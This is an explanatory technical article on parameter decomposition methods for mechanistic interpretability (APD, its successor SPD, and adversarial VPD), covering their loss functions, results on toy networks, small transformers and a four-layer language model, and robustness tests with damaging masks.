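The value of α therefore controls how finely the method divides the network. At zero, the shortest description is a single component containing the whole network, and at very high values every component has rank one. The argument for the rank term is weaker than that for the first term, because it assumes that someone needs a separate contribution for each rank-one piece, whereas deciding which components to keep takes only one number per component.

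### How APD trains the components

APD leaves the network's weights fixed and adjusts the components by gradient descent. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Run the original network on a batch of inputs and estimate each component's effect on the output, called its attribution.
2. Select the components with the largest attributions, an average of k per input.
3. Run the network again with only the selected components, so that its weights are κ(x) = Σ s_c(x)P_c, where s_c(x) is 1 for a selected component and 0 for the rest.
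4. Adjust the components to reduce three losses.

Measuring attributions exactly would mean running the network with every combination of components removed. APD uses gradients instead. If the network has d outputs f₁ to f_d, the attribution of component c is

A_c(x) = √[(1/d) Σₒ (Σᵢ (∂fₒ/∂θᵢ) P_c,ᵢ)²]

The inner sum, over all the weights, estimates how much output o would change without the component. The rest of the formula takes the root mean square over the outputs. If the network is just the matrix W and its components are A and B, their attributions are 4 and 0 on the input (1, 1), and 2 and 1 on (1, 0). If APD selected one component per input, it would select A both times. A alone gives the correct output for (1, 1), but for (1, 0) it gives (2, 2) instead of (3, 1).

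The three losses are

faithfulness = Σᵢ (θᵢ − Σ_c P_c,ᵢ)²

minimality = D(f(x|θ), f(x|κ(x)))

simplicity = Σ_c s_c(x) Σₘ |λ_c,ₘ|ᵖ

Here f(x|θ) is the network's output with weights θ, and D measures the difference between two outputs, such as the squared error or the KL divergence. The λ_c,ₘ are the singular values of all the matrices in component c. Training minimises a weighted sum of the three losses.

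The simplicity loss is a substitute for rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, which changes in jumps, so gradient descent cannot reduce it directly. The loss instead uses the sum of |λ|ᵖ over the singular values λ, which changes smoothly except at zero. When p is below 1, minimising this sum favours a few large singular values over many small ones. For example, a matrix with singular values 2 and 0 has rank one, and one with singular values 1 and 1 has rank two. At p = 0.5 their sums are 1.41 and 2, and as p approaches 0 the sums approach the ranks. Most of the experiments used p = 0.9, which gives 1.87 and 2. The sum is the p-th power of the Schatten quasi-norm ("quasi" because it violates the triangle inequality when p is below 1).

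APD stores each component as a sum of rank-one pieces uvᵀ and uses the length of u times the length of v in place of each singular value, which avoids calculating singular values at every step. Braun and colleagues treated the biases as one extra component that is always active, rather than decomposing them. In some experiments they also trained the selected components to match the network's hidden activations, since the components could otherwise produce the right output through a different computation from the network's.

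### Results on toy networks

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew.

| Network | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition, small | 5 features in 2 dimensions | One component per feature, about 11% too short |
| Superposition, larger | 40 features in 10 dimensions | One component per feature, about 7% too short |
| Compressed computation, one layer | 100 functions, 50 neurons | One main component per function, with some mixing |
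| Compressed computation, two layers | 100 functions, 25 neurons in each layer | Components span both layers, with more mixing |
| Written by hand | 4 functions, 10 neurons each | Mostly one function per component, with some weights misplaced |

The first two networks come from *Toy Models of Superposition* and compute ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W now has one column for each feature. If only the third feature is present, the input uses only the third column, and removing the others barely changes the output. Each column should therefore be a mechanism. In the small network, APD found all five columns, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 between a column and its component. A singular value decomposition gives only two pieces. APD's components were too short, however. Braun and colleagues suspect this is because the simplicity loss, which also falls when singular values shrink, competes with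 the need to reproduce the output.

The third network receives 100 numbers, each of which is zero 99% of the time and otherwise lies between −1 and 1. For each number xᵢ it should return xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). A fixed random matrix maps the numbers into a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions, an MLP layer with 50 neurons adds its output to the stream, and the transpose of the random matrix maps the result to the 100 outputs. Fifty neurons could compute 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and leave out the other 50. The trained network had a lower loss than this solution and treated all 100 inputs about equally, so it seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation.

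APD started with 130 components, because some usually become inactive during training. For each of the 100 functions, it found a component that used the same neurons as the original network did for that function. In tests that repeatedly removed a random half of the components, the error usually stayed small if the components for the inputs that were present were kept, and rose sharply if they were not. Sometimes the error was large even when those components were kept, because other components held part of the same function.

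Much of this mixing depends on the choice of k. On average, one of the 100 numbers in each input is nonzero, so a batch of 2,048 inputs needs about 2,048 components, but the exact number varies. With k = 1, about half the batches need more components than APD can select, which favors components that combine two functions. Braun and colleagues mainly used k = 1.28, which almost always lets APD select more components than the batch needs. APD then spread some functions over several components. Limiting the components to rank one in each layer largely solved both problems.

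The hand-written network is the only one in the table whose mechanisms did not have to be inferred after training. It adds up four functions built from sines and cosines, each switched on by its own input, and each neuron helps compute only one of them. APD was particularly difficult to train on this network. Even in the run that Braun and colleagues chose to show, some weights were in the wrong component, and some components had nonzero entries where the network has no weight. They suggest that hand-written networks may be harder to decompose than trained ones.

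### Why APD did not scale

Each APD component can have as many parameters as the whole network. Splitting a network with 100 million weights into 10,000 components would therefore require a trillion numbers, although storing each component as a few rank-one pieces would reduce this. APD also needed extensive tuning, especially of k and the coefficients of the three losses. In a toy network, researchers can calculate a good k from how often each input is present, but nobody knows how many mechanisms a language model uses on a typical sentence.

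APD's reliance on gradients is another weakness, because gradients describe only the effects of small changes. Suppose an attention head gives two tokens scores of 10 and 0, and one component supplies the whole score of 10. Softmax gives the first token a share of 0.99995. Small changes in the score barely affect this share, so the gradient-based estimate is that removing the component would lower it by about 0.0005. Removing the component would actually lower the share to 0.5. APD could therefore leave out a component that the head depends on.

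Components can cross layers, but the simplicity loss discourages it. Rank is a property of a single matrix, so a computation that uses one rank-one piece in each of two layers counts as rank two, even though the same computation might count as rank one in a single layer.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a successor to APD that replaces the fixed k with learned importance values, and reported further failures of APD. Braun and colleagues had argued that parameter components would avoid a problem with transcoders, which can describe a plain linear map with more and more entries, each for a smaller group of inputs. Their reasoning was that the components must add up to the original weights and the shortest description of a linear map is a single component. To test this, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey inserted an identity matrix, which passes its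 input on unchanged, into the middle of the superposition networks. The successor found the expected mechanisms, but APD did not. APD also struggled with a three-layer compressed-computation network.

The two methods even disagreed about the one-layer network. Both split the matrix that feeds the neurons into one part per input. APD also split the matrix that reads from the neurons into about 100 components, while its successor treated that matrix as a single mechanism of rank 50. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think APD was wrong because of a poorly chosen k, but they hadn't known which answer to expect. Agreement with the expected mechanisms is weaker evidence when researchers are unsure what those mechanisms are.

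### Does the test network compute in superposition?

Computation in superposition means computing more nonlinear functions than a layer has neurons, by relying on few inputs being present at once. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) proves that this is possible for some tasks, such as computing the logical AND of every pair of features. The compressed-computation network seemed to have learned computation in superposition through training. Braun and colleagues were unsure, partly because its solution seemed to depend less than expected on how rarely the inputs were present, so they chose a separate name.

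Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) argue that it is probably not an example, in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, which first appeared as a forum post in June 2025. They include Stefan Heimersheim, who had also worked on APD. Their explanation starts with the random matrix E that places the inputs in the residual stream. Its 100 directions are nearly perpendicular, but not exactly, so reading the inputs back with the transpose gives

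EᵀEx = (I − M)x

where I is the identity matrix and M is a matrix of small errors, typically about 0.03 in size. The correct answer is x + ReLU(x), and the stream already supplies (I − M)x. The MLP layer must therefore supply

ReLU(x) + Mx

In other words, the layer has a second task that nobody intended, which is to correct the mixing between inputs.

This extra task makes a lower loss possible. A layer that computes 50 ReLUs perfectly and ignores the other 50 has an average loss of 0.083 per function, adjusted for how often each input is present. (An ignored function has a loss of 1/6, because half its inputs are positive and their average square is 1/3.) The trained network reached about 0.06. When Bhagat and colleagues trained the layer on ReLU(x) alone, its loss on sparse inputs no longer fell below 0.083. With random matrices in place of M, the loss fell as the size of the entries increased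 to about 0.03, and rose again when they were much larger.

To test whether mixing was needed only to help training find a good solution, Bhagat and colleagues took a layer trained with mixing and continued training it without mixing. The loss immediately returned to the level of the simple solution. The neurons' read and write directions lay mostly among the 50 directions that I + M stretches most. Weights calculated from M alone beat the simple solution, but by less than the trained weights did, so part of the network's behaviour remains unexplained.

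The network does respond to all 100 inputs, and APD did identify which neurons handle each one. But this is no longer good evidence that APD can separate functions computed in superposition, since the network probably was not computing them that way. If the layer devotes much of its capacity to M, the 100 ReLU functions are also an incomplete list of its mechanisms. The same doubt applies to the two-layer network, which has the same random matrix and residual stream, although Bhagat and colleagues analysed only the one-layer version. The superposition networks are unaffected, but they test the easier problem of how a network stores features.

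One reader of the forum post suggested that superposition might need more discrete labels, a computation with several steps, or a loss that weights large errors more heavily. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found strong evidence that changing the loss works. They removed the residual connection, which also removed the mixing, and minimised the fourth power of the errors instead of the square. An error of 1 on one function and 0 on another gives about the same loss as two errors of 0.7 when the errors are squared (1 compared with 0.98), but about twice the loss when they are raised to the fourth power (1 compared with 0.48). Minimising the fourth power therefore favours computing every function fairly well over computing half of them perfectly.

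When trained on squared errors, the new network learned 50 of the 100 functions and did not learn the rest. When trained on the fourth powers of the errors, it learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 1/26 that of the best solution without superposition. Each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10–12 of these sets. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one input's activations onto another input's neurons, the largest output always matched the second input. A network built from the list of sets and only three numbers had 1.13 times the original's loss.

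This network is a better test for parameter decomposition because researchers worked out its mechanism without a decomposition method. A good decomposition of its first weight matrix would presumably have 100 parts, each connecting one input to its own set of neurons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to run this test on APD and its successor. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody had tested as of September 2026 whether parameter decomposition can separate a network's mechanisms from interference when the interference is known in advance.

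## Causal importance: learning when a component can be removed

APD keeps the components with the largest attributions. Its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), learns how far each part of the weights can be removed on a given input without changing the output. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, released it in June 2025. The company's summary, *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, compares the method to Jenga, in which players pull blocks out of a tower without toppling it.

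### Rank-one subcomponents

SPD splits each weight matrix W into rank-one pieces, called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ, summing over c from 1 to C

Training adjusts both the direction v_c that a subcomponent reads and the direction u_c that it writes. A subcomponent of GPT-2 Small's MLP output matrix takes 3,840 numbers to store, whereas a full-rank APD component takes about 2.4 million for that matrix alone.

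C can be larger than the number of rows or columns in the matrix. In the network that stores five features in two dimensions, SPD can therefore use five pieces for the first matrix, one per feature. The forum post *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* explains why five pieces also work for the second matrix, which maps the two dimensions back to five. These pieces read from overlapping directions, so a piece for an absent feature still produces some output, but the ReLU usually erases this interference.

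Some mechanisms need several subcomponents. The post's example is a network that stores the time of day as an angle, like the hand of a 24-hour clock. Moving the time forward three hours means rotating a two-dimensional vector by 45°, which takes two rank-one subcomponents. Both would be needed on the same inputs, so a researcher could group them into one component. SPD leaves this grouping to a later step, which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey did by hand in networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew.

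### Importance values and masks

Each subcomponent has its own small MLP, which predicts its causal importance, g, on the current input. If a is the activation entering the matrix, the MLP receives only the number v_c · a, called the inner activation. Its output is clipped to the range from 0 to 1. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c)r_c

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays in place. If g is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1. An importance of 0.95 means that removing up to 5% of the subcomponent should leave the output unchanged.

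Ideally, the masked network would match the original for every choice of the random numbers. This is the any-combination rule, with g setting how much of each part may be removed. Testing infinitely many combinations is impossible, so SPD draws new random numbers at every training step, and one draw per step was enough in the experiments.

### The losses and one training step

SPD minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

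faithfulness = (1/N) Σ (W_ij − Σ_c u_c,i v_c,j)²

stochastic reconstruction = D(f(x|W′), f(x|W))

layerwise reconstruction = average over matrices of D(f(x|W with one matrix masked), f(x|W))

importance minimality = Σ g_c(x)ᵖ

The faithfulness sum covers all N weights across the matrices. W′ stands for the masked weights, and D measures the difference between two outputs. Masking every matrix at once gives a noisy training signal, so SPD also uses a layerwise loss, which masks one matrix at a time. Without the minimality loss, SPD could set every importance to 1 and never remove anything.

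The exponent p can be greater than 1, which would not work in a sparse autoencoder because the autoencoder could split an activation of 1 into two of 0.5 and reduce the sum of squares from 1 to 0.5. If SPD splits a necessary subcomponent in two, both halves are still necessary, so each has an importance of about 1 and the sum rises from about 1 to about 2.

As an example of one training step, consider a network that consists only of the matrix W from the first section, with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). Suppose SPD has already found pieces A and B but also has a leftover piece Z, which multiplies the second input coordinate by 0.2 and adds the result to the first output coordinate. The three pieces sum to a matrix whose top-right entry is 1.2 instead of 1, so the faithfulness loss is 0.2²/4 = 0.01. The input is (1, 1) and the correct output is (4, 4). Let D be the squared error, p = 1 and the weight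 on the minimality loss 0.1. The layerwise loss can be left out because it adds nothing new when there is only one matrix.

| | A | B | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner activation | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Output without a mask | (4, 4) | (0, 0) | (0.2, 0) |
| Importance g | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Random number r | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Mask m | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.4 |
| Masked output | (3.8, 3.8) | (0, 0) | (0.08, 0) |
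| Slope of reconstruction loss with respect to g | −1.28 | 0 | −0.04 |
| Slope including the minimality loss | −1.18 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The masked outputs add up to (3.88, 3.8), which gives a reconstruction loss of 0.054. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so it adjusts the small MLPs to raise the importance of A and lower the other two. B's MLP receives 0 on this input but would receive 2 on (1, −1), so it can learn to give B a low importance here and a high one there. The same step also adjusts the directions that the pieces read and write. For instance, the faithfulness loss lowers the top-right entries, which add up to 1.2.

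### Importance, attribution and activation size

SPD makes large changes to components and measures the result, rather than relying on gradient-based attributions as APD does. In the earlier example of an attention head with scores of 10 and 0, a mask of 0.1 on the component behind the 10 reduces that score to 1, which lowers the first token's share of attention from almost 1 to 0.73. If the output depends on that share, training on the reconstruction loss will raise the component's importance.

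A part can also have an importance of 1 even when removing it alone wouldn't change the output. In the earlier example min(1, a + b), SPD can assign an importance of 1 to a and 0 to b, although removing only a has no effect.

A subcomponent can be very active without being important, for example when a ReLU blocks its effect. Bushnaq and colleagues measure its activation as v_c · a multiplied by the length of u_c, which gives the signed size of what it writes. Each small MLP in SPD receives only the inner activation, so it predicts the same importance for two inputs with the same inner activation, even if a later layer suppresses the subcomponent's effect on only one of them. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey acknowledged that predicting importance might require information from elsewhere in the network.

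### Why the importance is not itself the mask

Earlier researchers trained masks and used them directly to remove weights. SPD could likewise multiply each subcomponent by g, but then the small MLPs could do part of the network's computation. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* illustrates this with a 2×2 identity matrix. The correct decomposition has two subcomponents, and most inputs need both.

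Suppose the inputs always lie along one of four lines, at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°. A false decomposition could have one subcomponent for each line that copies inputs along it, and the MLPs could switch on only the matching one. Every input would then need one subcomponent instead of two, which would lower the minimality loss. The four subcomponents add up to twice the identity matrix, but two more that are never switched on could subtract the excess, making the faithfulness loss zero.

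On the input (1, 0), the 0° piece alone correctly writes (1, 0). But if the random masks are 0.9 for the 45° piece, 0.3 for the 135° piece and 0.2 for the piece that subtracts the first coordinate, the output becomes (1.4, 0.3). Random masking therefore makes the reconstruction loss penalise the false decomposition, even though the decomposition gives the correct output when all the supposedly unimportant pieces are removed together.

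Because the MLPs only set the limits for random masks, they have much less scope to compute the output themselves. Researchers can therefore use more complex networks to predict importance. With a sparse autoencoder, a very complex encoder might find features that the original network does not really represent, but that worry does not arise here.

### Results on toy networks

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested SPD on the superposition networks that Braun and colleagues had used for APD, and on versions with an identity matrix inserted in the middle. The table compares each column of the first matrix with the part that matches it best. Direction is the average cosine similarity between the two, and length is the part's length divided by the column's. A perfect match scores 1 on both.

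| Network | APD direction | APD length | SPD direction | SPD length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with identity matrix | Failed | Failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with identity matrix | Failed | Failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

In the smallest network, SPD used five of the 20 subcomponents available for the first matrix, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. It split the 2×2 identity matrix into two subcomponents, as expected. Their individual directions have no special meaning, since many other pairs also add up to the identity.

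SPD largely avoids APD's shrinkage because its minimality loss penalises importance values, not the size of the weights. The importance values can shrink a little, but this does less harm because a value of 0.95 still allows a mask of 1, so the subcomponent can keep its full size.

The compressed-computation networks give weaker evidence, because researchers now doubt that their mechanisms are the ones assumed in the APD paper. In the one-layer network, SPD had exactly 100 subcomponents for the MLP's input matrix, so finding one for each of the 100 functions proves little. The match between the subcomponents and the neurons used for each function is better evidence. In a three-layer network with 102 functions and 51 neurons, SPD started with 500 subcomponents and also found one for each function. Results for the two- and three-layer networks varied with the random seed, and in the two-layer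 network the subcomponents' effects were slightly too large, for reasons the researchers did not understand.

SPD does not need APD's k, the number of active components, but researchers still have to choose the weight on the minimality loss. In the one-layer network, when the weight was too low, SPD marked many subcomponents as important for a single input. Too high a weight pushed importance values well below 1, made the reconstruction worse and split the MLP's output matrix into about 100 parts instead of 50. In a forum post about their later work, Bushnaq and colleagues attributed this splitting to a mathematical error in SPD, which had let importance values fall slightly below zero in the mask calculation to keep gradients from vanishing.

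The weights that worked ranged from 0.003 in the smallest network to 0.000005 in the three-layer one. Goodfire says SPD is much less sensitive than APD but "still exhibits non-trivial sensitivity". One likely reason is that APD trained only the selected components to reproduce the output, whereas in SPD even a subcomponent with importance 0 is partly present on most training steps, so training can correct a mistaken importance value.

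Storing rank-one pieces saves memory, but training still takes a lot of compute. The layerwise loss requires a separate run of the network for every matrix, which would mean 48 extra runs per step for the attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small.

### Decomposing small transformers

In a transformer, the same token can matter in one place and not in another. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) gives the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". If both occurrences of "bank" have the same activation, SPD's small MLPs must give them the same importance, although the second probably matters more for what follows "manager". Christensen and Smith put a single attention head before the MLPs so the predicted importance can depend on the other tokens and their positions. At a length of 1,024 tokens, this slowed training from about nine steps per second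 to six.

They tested it on a transformer with two attention layers, one head in each and no MLP layers. Each input contained a special token twice, once at a random position and once at the end, and the network had to predict the token that followed the first occurrence. Researchers call the usual solution an induction circuit:

1. In the first layer, the token after the first special token takes information from it, which marks that token as its successor.
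2. In the second layer, the final special token finds the marked token and copies its identity.

SPD recovered this circuit, using one subcomponent each for the query, key and value matrices in the first layer and for the query and key matrices in the second. The second layer's value matrix used 11, with about five active at the marked position on average. Christensen and Smith think it needs more because it has to distinguish 128 possible tokens, which a single direction cannot do well. SPD also found a smaller decomposition than a method that deleted pieces of the singular value decomposition one by one.

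With every mask set to its importance value, the final predictions were almost identical to the original network's, with a KL divergence of about 0.0001. The attention patterns in the first layer differed much more, by 0.385, probably because the first layer's query subcomponent is active only at the marked token. At other positions the head has no query, so it spreads its attention evenly. This does not affect the answer, but it means the decomposition leaves out much of what the head does.

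Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 Small using only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". So little data makes a false decomposition easy. SPD could produce a shortcut in the last layer that writes "golf" directly, concealed among weights that the two sentences do not use. Random masks did not reliably prevent this. The researchers added losses that mask only a random selection of layers and leave the others unchanged, so that a shortcut could not rely on the rest of the decomposed network.

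They found 96 active subcomponents. In the first MLP layer, two were active only on parts of Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". For each of these, they removed the matching direction from the original matrix W:

W − (ûᵀWv̂)ûv̂ᵀ

where û and v̂ are the subcomponent's two directions, scaled to length one. This sharply reduced the probability of the correct sport and had little effect on a set of 100 other factual sentences. After the edit for Woods, the model still completed "The most famous athlete in golf is" with "Tiger Woods", so it had lost the connection in only one direction.

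The experiment shows that SPD can find weights that a particular prediction depends on, but not that these weights store the fact. Removing a subcomponent that helps the model recognise the name "Woods" would also lower the probability of "golf". Testing other facts about Woods could distinguish the two explanations. Christensen and Smith note that the count of 96 is a poor measure of how little of the model the sentences need, because an attention head with no active query or key subcomponents still averages information over the tokens. They did not use their new attention-based importance function in the GPT-2 experiment, so they tested it only on the toy network.

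### What random masks can miss

SPD's reconstruction loss measures the average damage over random masks, but a damaging combination can be so rare that training never samples it.

For example, suppose ten parts each have the value 1, and the output is the smaller of 1 and their sum. Any one part is enough to give the correct output of 1. If all ten have an importance of 0, each mask is a random number between 0 and 1, and the output is wrong only if the ten masks add up to less than 1. With n parts, this happens with probability 1/n!.

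| Duplicate parts | Chance that random masks reveal an error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2 |
| 5 | 1 in 120 |
| 10 | 1 in 3.6 million |

With ten parts, the average squared error is therefore below 0.0000003. If the weight on the minimality loss is 0.00001, reducing the last part's importance from 1 to 0 lowers the weighted minimality loss by more than it raises the error. SPD would mark all ten parts as unimportant, even though removing them all changes the output from 1 to 0.

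Small effects that normally cancel, such as those of the 10,000 parts in the earlier example, cause similar trouble. Removing all the parts that raise the output changes it by 5, but random masks typically change it by only about 0.03.

Bushnaq and colleagues later trained decompositions of language models with random masks alone, and found permitted masks that gave a worse reconstruction than random predictions would. VPD and the targeted method of Vigouroux and Sharkey keep SPD's rule that a mask must lie between g and 1, but also search that range for the masks that give the worst reconstruction.

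## Adversarial ablation and the decomposition of a whole language model

Bushnaq and colleagues published adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) in May 2026. SPD trains with random masks, and VPD also searches for the most damaging ones during training. They applied VPD to every attention and MLP matrix of a small language model, using a broad sample of text. Earlier methods had decomposed only toy networks, or GPT-2 Small on two sentences.

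### Mechanistic faithfulness

Bushnaq and colleagues call a decomposition mechanistically faithful if, on every input, any set of components that includes all the important ones reproduces the network's output. This restates the any-combination rule in terms of the components that are kept.

Without this rule, a decomposition could be a lookup table, an extreme case of the useless decompositions that APD also had to exclude. Suppose a network is a single weight of 3 that multiplies its input, and the training data has 1,000 different inputs. A decomposition could give each input its own component, a weight of 3 marked as important on that input only. A final component of −2,997, important on no input, would make the components add up to the network's weight. One component would then be enough to produce the exact output for each training input. But the decomposition would present a single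 operation as 1,000 separate ones, and it would have no component for a new input.

The any-combination rule excludes the lookup table because keeping just one extra component of 3 makes the weight 6 and doubles the output.

The rule also lets researchers combine explanations of single inputs, as in the earlier example of two cancelling parts. Suppose the components in a set S₁ explain the output on input x₁, and those in S₂ explain the output on x₂. Keeping both sets means keeping everything important on x₁, plus some parts that are unimportant there. If f(x | S) is the output when only the components in S remain, the rule therefore implies

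f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁) and f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₂)

In the lookup table, combining two explanations gives a weight of 6, which is wrong for both inputs. With a faithful decomposition, a researcher could in principle merge explanations of single prompts into an account of, for example, how the model closes brackets, and eventually into an account of the whole model. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know whether their decomposition is faithful enough for this.

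### The five losses

VPD keeps SPD's rank-one subcomponents and its rule for masks. Training minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

| Loss | What increases it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | Random masks change the model's predictions | 0.5 |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Deliberately damaging masks change the predictions | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | Many subcomponents are important for one token | 0.0002 |
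| Frequency minimality | One subcomponent is important for many tokens | 0.0001 |
| Leftover size | The subcomponents do not add up to the original matrix | 10,000,000 |

The last weight is so large because the loss it multiplies is tiny, about 0.0000024 at the end of training.

In SPD, the subcomponents add up only approximately to the original matrix. VPD puts the difference into an extra component for each matrix, called the Δ-component:

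Δ = W − Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Including Δ makes the sum exact by definition. VPD fixes Δ's importance at 0, so the model has to work no matter how much of Δ the masks remove. Unlike a subcomponent, Δ can have a rank above one and could hide a complicated computation, so VPD also penalises its size.

A transformer predicts the importance values from the activations entering all 24 decomposed matrices, for every token in the passage, whereas each of SPD's small MLPs received a single number. This transformer's dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model. As in SPD, the outputs only limit the masks, so even a network this large can do little of the language model's computation.

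### Searching for damaging masks

The stochastic loss still uses a random r in SPD's mask formula, m = g + (1 − g)r. For the adversarial loss, the program chooses r by projected gradient ascent. It calculates how the KL divergence from the original predictions would change with each r, then moves every r in the direction that increases the divergence. If an r leaves the range from 0 to 1, the program sets it to the nearest end. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* points out that this search tests the subcomponents and the predictions of their importance at the same time.

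In the earlier example of 10,000 small effects that cancel, the gradient shows which parts raise the output and which lower it. The search can therefore remove one group and keep the other, which random masks almost never do.

A decomposition may survive the search only because the search missed a damaging mask. In the example of ten duplicate parts, the output stays at exactly 1 until the masks add up to less than 1. The gradient is zero until then, so it gives no indication that removing more would do damage.

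Because a long search at every training step would be slow, VPD carries the r values over from one batch of text to the next and updates them three times per step. The text changes with each batch, so these values have to do damage on many different passages. Bushnaq and colleagues kept the stochastic loss mainly because it prevents training from stalling early. It also stops training from improving the worst cases at the expense of ordinary ones. Both losses mask a random selection of the matrices at each step, which replaces SPD's compute-intensive layerwise loss.

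### The frequency penalty

A rank-one subcomponent can still combine unrelated mechanisms. If two mechanisms write in the same direction u but read different directions, their sum is

uv₁ᵀ + uv₂ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ

which is again a single rank-one piece. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a subcomponent seemed to do one job when its inner activation was strongly positive and an unrelated job when it was strongly negative.

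An extreme case comes from *Ping pong computation in superposition*, a 2025 forum post by Alex Gibson about networks in which exactly one circuit is active at a time. The construction can fit 64 rank-one circuits into layers 21 neurons wide. Groups of eight circuits share the same origin or target neurons, so the sum of a group's matrices is also rank-one. Whether the decomposition has 64 separate pieces or eight merged ones, only one piece is active on any input. The importance minimality loss is therefore the same in both cases and does not favor separating the circuits.

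VPD's frequency penalty breaks the tie. For a batch of T tokens it is

(1/T) Σ s_c log₂(1 + s_c), where s_c = Σ g_cᵖ

The first sum is over the subcomponents and the second is over the tokens. Suppose two mechanisms are each needed on 100 tokens of a batch, but never on the same token. A single subcomponent containing both has s = 200 and contributes 200 × log₂ 201 = 1,530 before the division by T. Two separate subcomponents contribute a total of 2 × 100 × log₂ 101 = 1,332, so splitting the mechanisms lowers the penalty by 13%. If both were needed on the same 200 tokens, splitting them would double the penalty.

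The formula came mostly from trial and error. Bushnaq and colleagues also justify it theoretically, arguing that a frequently used subcomponent takes more bits to describe because errors in it affect more predictions. They are not confident that the formula is the best measure of simplicity.

None of the losses favours separating mechanisms that are always used together. One reader of the forum post by Bushnaq and colleagues raised a related worry that the circuits most worth understanding, such as one behind deceptive behaviour, might be active on many tokens, so a method that looks for rarely used parts might handle them badly.

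### Reconstructing the model

The language model has four layers and 67 million weights. About 28 million of these are in the 24 decomposed matrices, and nearly all the rest are in the table of token embeddings, which Bushnaq and colleagues did not decompose. They trained VPD on 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the model.

VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents. By the end, 9,972 were still "alive", meaning their average importance was above one in a million. At each token position, an average of 205 of these, or 2.1%, had an importance above zero. Writing out the 24 matrices in full could take up to 18,432 rank-one pieces, so 205 is a large reduction if those subcomponents give the right predictions.

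The table gives the cross-entropy loss on new text, without the Δ-components. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| Masks | Loss (nats) | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents kept whole | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Kept whole if importance is above 0, otherwise removed | 2.94 | 11.8% |
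| Kept whole if importance is above 0.1, otherwise removed | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importance values used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Kept whole if importance is above 0.5, otherwise removed | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Loss falls slowly late in training, so even a rise of 0.01 nats is equivalent to losing nearly a fifth of the training. Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above zero raises the loss by 0.23 nats, to the level the model reached after about an eighth of its training. The sparse autoencoder tested on GPT-4 in 2024 replaced activations at only one layer, and the resulting loss corresponded to about 10% of GPT-4's training. This comparison is rough, because the same loss increase can correspond to very different amounts of training in different models.

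Removing every unimportant subcomponent did more damage than removing a random amount of each. Random masks leave half of each unimportant subcomponent in place on average, and with thousands of subcomponents they almost never remove nearly everything at once. The adversarial loss seems to help, because in an otherwise identical run without it, the decomposition did much worse when the masks removed most of every unimportant subcomponent.

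### Attacking the finished decomposition

To test robustness, Bushnaq and colleagues ran new searches for damaging masks on 128 passages of 512 tokens. Each search had to use the same masks for every passage.

| Search steps | KL divergence from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8 nats. After 160 steps, the masked model is much worse than this uniform guess because it gives almost no probability to the tokens that are likely under the original model. With masks from a 20-step search, it can still produce text that is not complete nonsense.

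These masks affect only the Δ-components and subcomponents that VPD had marked as at least partly removable. Removing supposedly unimportant parts can completely change the output, so the importance values are strictly wrong. Bushnaq and colleagues think better searches during training could make decompositions substantially more robust.

### "The princess lost her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A token uses 205 subcomponents on average, so these three tokens would use roughly 600, many of which have nothing to do with predicting "her". To isolate the relevant ones, Bushnaq and colleagues froze the subcomponents and trained new importance values for this prompt alone. They trained the values to keep the probability of "her" high with as few subcomponents marked important as possible.

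One search used the importance values directly as masks, as most earlier methods for finding subnetworks do, and kept six subcomponents. The other used random and adversarial masks and kept 150. The table shows the probability of "her" with each set.

| Masks used in the test | Six subcomponents | 150 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| Importance values | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial, four steps | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

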